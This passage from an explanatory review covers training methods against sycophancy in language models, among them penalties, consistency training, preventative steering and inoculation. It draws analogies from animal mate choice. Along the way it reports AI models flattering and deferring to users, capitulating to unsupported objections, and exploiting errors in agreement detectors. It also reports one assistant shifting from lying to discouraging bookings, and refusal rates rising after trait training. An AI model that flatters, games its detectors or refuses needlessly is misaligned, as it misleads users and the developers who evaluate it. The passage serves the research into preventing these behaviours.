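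Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also propose a single penalty that keeps average agreement from rising. But agreement can still rise sharply on some prompts. In the earlier example where the judge favoured agreement on 35% of prompts, a penalty of about 0.45 at $\beta = 3$ keeps the overall rate at 20%, but the rate on those prompts rises to 57%.

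Papadatos and Freedman showed in 2024 that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward can reduce sycophancy in best-of-$N$ selection. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their minimal version, and they warn that training could exploit errors in the program that detects agreement, especially when an answer only implies agreement with a belief. For example, a model could polish the essay about Sydney without stating that Sydney is the capital.

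Even a perfect correction only keeps agreement at its starting level. If a model already flatters most of the time after supervised fine-tuning, a similar penalty on flattery would leave it flattering about as often.

### Starting from a less sycophantic model

In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google tried to reduce sycophancy with synthetic data. They took claims from public datasets, attached an invented user's opinion at random so that it carried no information about the truth, and trained models to judge each claim by whether it was true. They left out claims that the model couldn't already judge correctly. After training, the models agreed with the user about 5 to 10 percentage points less often on Perez and colleagues' opinion questions, and the larger models mostly stopped endorsing obviously wrong sums just because a user had endorsed them.

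*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses the model's own answers instead. The researchers asked the model a question on its own, then asked it again with a remark favoring a wrong answer, such as "I like answer A". They trained the model to respond to the second version as it had responded to the first. For comparison, they also trained it on answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model. Those answers could teach the model outdated standards and reduce its abilities. Fresh answers from the model being trained avoid these problems and are less likely to bring in another model's habits.

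In these training pairs, however, the user's preferred answer is always wrong, so a model could learn to ignore users altogether. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) gives some reason to worry about this. It compares how often models adopt a position when the user endorses it and when a source described as reliable does. Among open-weight models, including versions with simple treatments for sycophancy, the two rates correlated at 0.90, so models that deferred less to users also tended to learn less from reliable sources.

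The treatments in that comparison were instructions and changes to activations, so the result may not apply to consistency training. Still, it means that a lower sycophancy score isn't enough to show that a model has improved. The model may only have become what Yao and colleagues call firmer, meaning that it is harder for anyone to change its answer.

Yang and colleagues argue that developers should start even earlier, by choosing and altering the data for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. This recommendation follows from their finding that most sycophancy is present before preference training, though they didn't test whether cleaner data would remove it.

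### Changing what the model learns from the same data

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, like Yang and colleagues' sycophancy direction. Subtracting it while the model writes an answer can suppress the trait, but may also damage other abilities. In *preventative steering*, developers add the vector during training and remove it afterwards. With a sycophancy vector added, the model already flatters as the training examples do, so there is less pressure to build flattery into its parameters. Similarly, if a researcher glued the same long tail onto every male widowbird, females could no longer favour males with naturally long tails.

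Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, measured how much the method interferes with learning new facts. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 new facts, which raised its accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93% but also made it invent more. When they used preventative steering to bring invention back to its original level, accuracy on the new facts was 79%. Subtracting the vector from the finished model's activations instead reduced that accuracy to 37%. In a separate test on harmless medical data, preventative steering lowered sycophancy almost to zero and barely changed general knowledge.

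The method works less well when the training data is strongly sycophantic. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that raised the targeted trait (sycophancy or hallucination) to scores of 89–100%. They then repeated the training with increasing amounts of steering. The table shows the results for sycophancy at the strongest setting.

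| Model | Sycophancy that remained | Success of attacks seeking harmful answers (HarmBench) | Compliance with unsafe requests (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% | 8.5% → about 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8% | 20% → 14% | Rose slightly |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4% | 48% → 48% | 42% → 59% |

Scores on a general knowledge test changed by at most 2.1 points as steering increased, so a developer who checked only knowledge would have missed the changes in safety. The safety changes don't follow a clear pattern, and each result comes from one training run, so some may be due to chance. Steering against hallucination had a much larger effect on safety, reducing the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5 7B from 72.3% to 4.4%, perhaps by undoing damage from the hallucination data.

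Developers can get a similar effect with an instruction. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers told the model to misbehave during training and dropped the instruction afterwards. This reduced learned sycophancy with little disruption to the skills they wanted to teach. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), Riché, Tan and colleagues replaced the instruction with a small, removable set of parameters that they had trained only on the unwanted trait. They compared these adapters with other methods in nine experiments where the data taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together.

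Methods that suppressed more of the unwanted trait also tended to lose more of the wanted one. On average, the adapters gave the best trade-offs, followed by preventative steering and inoculation prompting, though the uncertainty was large. A KL penalty did worst overall, even at its best strength for each experiment.

Another option is to retrain only the few neurons most closely linked to sycophancy. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) reports that this makes the change easier to interpret, but too much training on so few neurons can erase other abilities. All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how well the methods would work in preference training.

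### Rewarding beneficial traits

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried to strengthen good behaviour directly. They replaced 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run with conversations that tested 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of training on ordinary data alone.

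In one test conversation, a user who is about to stop taking a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, says they don't need a doctor and asks for calming films. The ordinary model lists some films, accepting the user's framing in a way that tests of social sycophancy penalise. The trait-trained model first warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures and suggests getting medical advice.

The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that were separate from the training data, including Perez and colleagues' sycophancy questions. Thirty of the differences were statistically significant improvements, and three were significant declines. The average improvement was 9.1 percentage points. The reward seems to have caused the improvement, because training on the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations.

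Part of the improvement may come from the model refusing more often. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at questions that both models answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. But on a test of scheming (covertly working against the developer), the gain was only 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so refusals may explain most of the improvement on that test.

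The sycophancy questions measure whether a model agrees with opinions, not whether it gives in when corrected. Rewarding openness to correction could make a model give in too easily, unless the graders also check whether the correction was right.

The effects of the training also seemed to last. When the models were instructed to give bad medical advice, the ordinary model's average score on five health evaluations fell by 0.251 and the trait-trained model's fell by 0.119. Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. On a test of broader misbehaviour, the trait-trained model's score then fell by 0.08, while the comparison model's fell by 0.36. But this comparison model hadn't had any reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have offered the same protection.

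No independent team seems to have replicated the study, and related work gives mixed results. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained an open model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow written constitutions. The model learned even arbitrary preferences, such as for particular cheeses, and became less likely to exploit flaws in some tasks to earn reward. However, in a test of AI agents, two of the three trained versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model. The third, whose training explained the values behind the rules, took them about as often as the original.

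Training a good trait can also strengthen a bad one. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning on cooperation made all three models more likely to comply with harmful requests. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) cites earlier work in which training for empathy made models more likely to promote conspiracy theories or give problematic advice. Cooperation and empathy are close to the agreeable behaviour that developers may be trying to control, so they seem riskier to train than truthfulness.

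### When the signal disappears but the preference remains

Removing a trait doesn't necessarily remove the preference that favoured it. Male Pacific field crickets sing to attract females, but in Hawaii their song also attracts a fly whose larvae eat the crickets alive. In 2006 Marlene Zuk and colleagues reported that a wing mutation had silenced more than 90% of males on Kauai in fewer than 20 generations.

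The species still responded to song after the song had disappeared. In 2008 Nathan Bailey and Zuk raised females in silence to imitate conditions on Kauai. These females responded more readily to recorded song than females that had grown up hearing it, and they were less choosy about which song. A preference that remains after its signal is gone can also favour a new signal. In 2018 Robin Tinghitella and colleagues described males on another Hawaiian island with a new, purring song that attracted females but seemed to attract few flies.

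Preferences don't always last, though. Males of the swordtail *Xiphophorus birchmanni* have largely lost the sword that males of closely related species still grow. In 2006 Bob Wong and Gil Rosenthal found that females of this species preferred males without swords, so a male that regained one would have no advantage with them. The crickets lost their song very recently, and their preference for it may weaken with time.

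A frozen reward model has no such tendency to change. Suppose synthetic data reduces a model's agreement with a false belief from 20% to 2%, but the judge still gives agreement an extra point. The exact solution for preference training at $\beta = 3$ then raises agreement to 29%, above the original 20%. If the developer corrects the judge but doesn't treat the model, agreement stays at 20%, so keeping it at 2% takes both interventions.

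Developers can test whether the judge still favors flattery by having it score flattering answers written by another model. Basolo used a similar test on female fish, showing them males with artificial swords.

### How sycophancy could return

The most direct way to test for relapse would be to remove sycophancy from a model, continue with ordinary training, and measure whether the sycophancy returns. Nobody seems to have published this test, but other results suggest several ways a relapse could happen.

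A later dataset can bring the behaviour back without containing any examples of it. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, preference training on Tülu 3's original data reduced capitulation, but training on neutral-looking pairs from two Qwen models more than doubled it. A developer who tested only the SFT checkpoint would miss the increase.

The increase can also come after preference training. After supervised fine-tuning, most of OLMo 3's increase on Yang and colleagues' opinion questions came in the final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Social sycophancy fell slightly in the same stage, so a developer who measured only social sycophancy would have concluded that the model had improved.

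Sometimes an intervention only hides the trait. In Riché and colleagues' tests, models trained with inoculation prompting could show the unwanted trait again when a new prompt shared keywords with the original instruction, copied its structure, or even gave the opposite instruction. The adapters caused fewer and weaker relapses, although the version that kept most of the wanted trait had more of them.

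An intervention against one form of sycophancy may also miss another. Blank and colleagues cite evidence that agreement and flattery lie along independent directions in a model's activations, so steering against one needn't reduce the other. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) warns that two models with the same sycophancy score may need different treatments, for example if one seeks approval and the other avoids conflict. Training could then shift a model from a form the developer penalises to one that nobody measures, as happened when Williams and colleagues' booking assistant stopped lying and began discouraging bookings.

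### Choosing an intervention and checking it

Most of the evidence indicates that base models already defer to users, so correcting preference data can't remove the source of the deference. Consistency training is a better fit because it directly targets how a user's claim changes the model's answer. To keep the model from becoming stubborn, developers could add examples in which the user is right or cites a reliable source, and reward the model for changing its answer.

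Yao and colleagues found that capitulation to a bare objection mostly appears during post-training, so developers have a better chance of preventing it there. Blank and colleagues almost eliminated capitulation in OLMo 3 by preferring the smaller Qwen model's answers, but this badly reduced accuracy. A gentler approach would add conversations in which the model keeps its answer after an unsupported objection and changes it after a good argument. These recommendations are inferences from where each behaviour arises, since no study seems to have compared the treatments on both behaviours.

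The same evidence suggests what to measure at each stage.

| Stage | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Flattery in the example answers, and capitulation in the models that wrote them | Deference, capitulation and flattery separately, and whether the model accepts good corrections |
| Preference training | The judge's scores for matched flattering and frank answers, including extreme ones, and capitulation in the writers of each side of the pairs | The same tests, and how often people accept the model's wrong answers |
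| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | How often suggestions in the prompts are right | The same tests, with extra questions that the model finds hard |

Tests of capitulation should include objections that don't name another answer, since OLMo 3's increase in capitulation didn't show up when the user named one. Developers should also repeat their general safety tests after each stage, because steering against sycophancy and training for cooperation both changed how models responded to harmful requests.
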